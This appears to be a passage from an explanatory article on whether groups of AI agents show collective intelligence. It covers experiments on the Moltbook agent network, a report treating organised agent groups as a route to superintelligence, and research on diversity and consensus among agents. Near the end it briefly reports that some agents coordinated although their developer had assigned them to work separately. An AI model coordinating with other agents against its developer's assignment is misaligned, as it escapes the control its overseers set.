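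The agents that took part hardly influenced one another. Li, Li and Zhou compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were. Agents also didn't move towards the kind of post that had earned them the most votes, although the global brain Heylighen imagined would have to learn from such feedback. No agent kept a leading position for long. The researchers posted 45 requests for the names of influential agents or notable posts, and only one got an answer that referred to real ones.

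Twelve days is a short time for a society to develop. Comparing meanings might also miss some kinds of influence, such as when an agent adopts another's plan but keeps writing about its usual subjects.

In *Superminds Test* (April 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested more directly whether Moltbook had any collective intelligence. They disguised their own agents as ordinary members and had them post three kinds of task. The hardest was answering questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which are meant to be at the limit of what AI models can answer. The easiest was continuing a sequence of numbers.

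| Task | Number of posts | Posts with no reply | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer on 4 posts |
| School mathematics, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 replies |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies |

Two models that many Moltbook agents used were tested on the exam questions to estimate what the best member could do alone. GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 percent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 percent, compared with 0.19 percent for Moltbook. Of the 35 questions that received comments, four had at least one comment with the right answer, but the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on only three. Alone, GPT-5.2 answered five of the 35 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven.

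The group therefore didn't beat its members, but the result for those 35 questions is weak evidence about how well agents reason together. In a second run, GPT-5.2 answered only three of the same questions correctly, so a difference of one or two correct answers means little. An AI judge also rated about three-quarters of the comments superficial or irrelevant, and most discussions across the whole site ended after a single round of replies.

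The school mathematics problems show more clearly that the agents failed because most of them never tried. Of the 12 replies that attempted an answer, 11 were correct, so the agents who tried could gather facts from several comments. Woolley's volunteers had agreed to work together, in some cases for up to five hours, whereas nobody had told the agents on Moltbook to solve strangers' problems. The *Superminds Test* shows that a large crowd of capable agents doesn't organise itself automatically, but it gives little evidence of what the same agents could do if someone organised them.

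### Could cooperation produce superintelligence?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats organised groups of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger or faster versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself. The report's standard for superintelligence is higher than Bostrom's in 1998, because the system has to be more capable than large organisations of people, not just the best individuals.

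AI agents could cooperate in several ways that might make them behave like a collective mind. A company staffed entirely by AI could divide up a problem too large for any one agent. Agents could also trade with each other, using prices and auctions to allocate work without a central planner. Or many copies of one agent could follow a central plan. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because a chief executive can't talk to everyone, but an AI chief executive might exchange detailed information with every worker.

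Such a group could have its own feedback loop. If specialised agents do the same work with less computing power, the group can use the savings to run more agents, which allows further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues don't know how important this would be. At present, "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions, and groups tend to gain more from working on several things at once than from having different skills.

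Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human groups mainly to the division of labor and the members' different skills. They leave open how much copies of one language model can improve one another's work, even if each copy gets different instructions.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much similarity can cost. Suppose a group averages its members' estimates of some quantity, and any two members' errors have a correlation of *ρ* (rho). A group of *N* is then only as accurate as this number of equally good but independent members:

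*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.5, sixteen agents provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and even a million provide no more than two would. Experiments have found a similar pattern in tasks more complicated than averaging estimates. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two agents with different models and assigned personalities outperformed sixteen identical ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small trial to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, so that developers can tell whether adding more would help.

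Copies can still help one another when they find different things, because a copy that searches one website learns something the others don't know. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected up to eight copies of one model through a shared memory and gave them 100 questions that required searching the web. Each copy became more accurate as others joined, up to about five copies, and the group's combined answers also improved. But eight copies can also do more searching than one, and the experiment didn't compare them with a single copy given the resources of all eight.

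Discussion can also remove the differences a group started with. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), groups of 25 agents with different assigned personalities discussed contested topics for ten rounds. Their views became more alike than when the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. The groups became more extreme rather than settling on a middle position, and in 53 runs every agent that took a position ended up on the same side. Unlike Moltbook's agents, which barely affected each other, these agents took part in an organised discussion and lost much of the disagreement that might have been useful.

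### A team, a market or a superorganism?

The successful groups in these experiments are most like teams. Someone gives the agents a common task and decides how they will share information. They do best when the work divides easily and a coordinator checks it. A company might use a large group of agents in the same way to search DNA databases. Moltbook's agents had no common task, and behaved more like people who pin notices to the same board and rarely read one another's.

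Moltbook looked more like a market when thousands of posts promoted the creation of digital tokens similar to joke cryptocurrencies. Li, Li and Zhou take this as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when there is a reward. But a market also guides people's decisions through prices. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they never learn why it is scarce. Nothing in the token episode shows that prices directed the agents' work in this way, and many agents may have just imitated one another.

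There is even less evidence of a superorganism, whose members, by Shulman's definition, are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Agents can all reach the same opinion without being loyal to each other. Most instances of an AI model end when their task does, but they usually have no choice about it, so we can't call that a sacrifice. Chan and colleagues report that in 2026 some agents coordinated even though their developer had assigned them to work separately. Agents with similar training and tasks might do that because it helps each of them. To find out whether agents would put the group first, researchers would have to let an agent choose between completing its own task and abandoning it so that the others could succeed.
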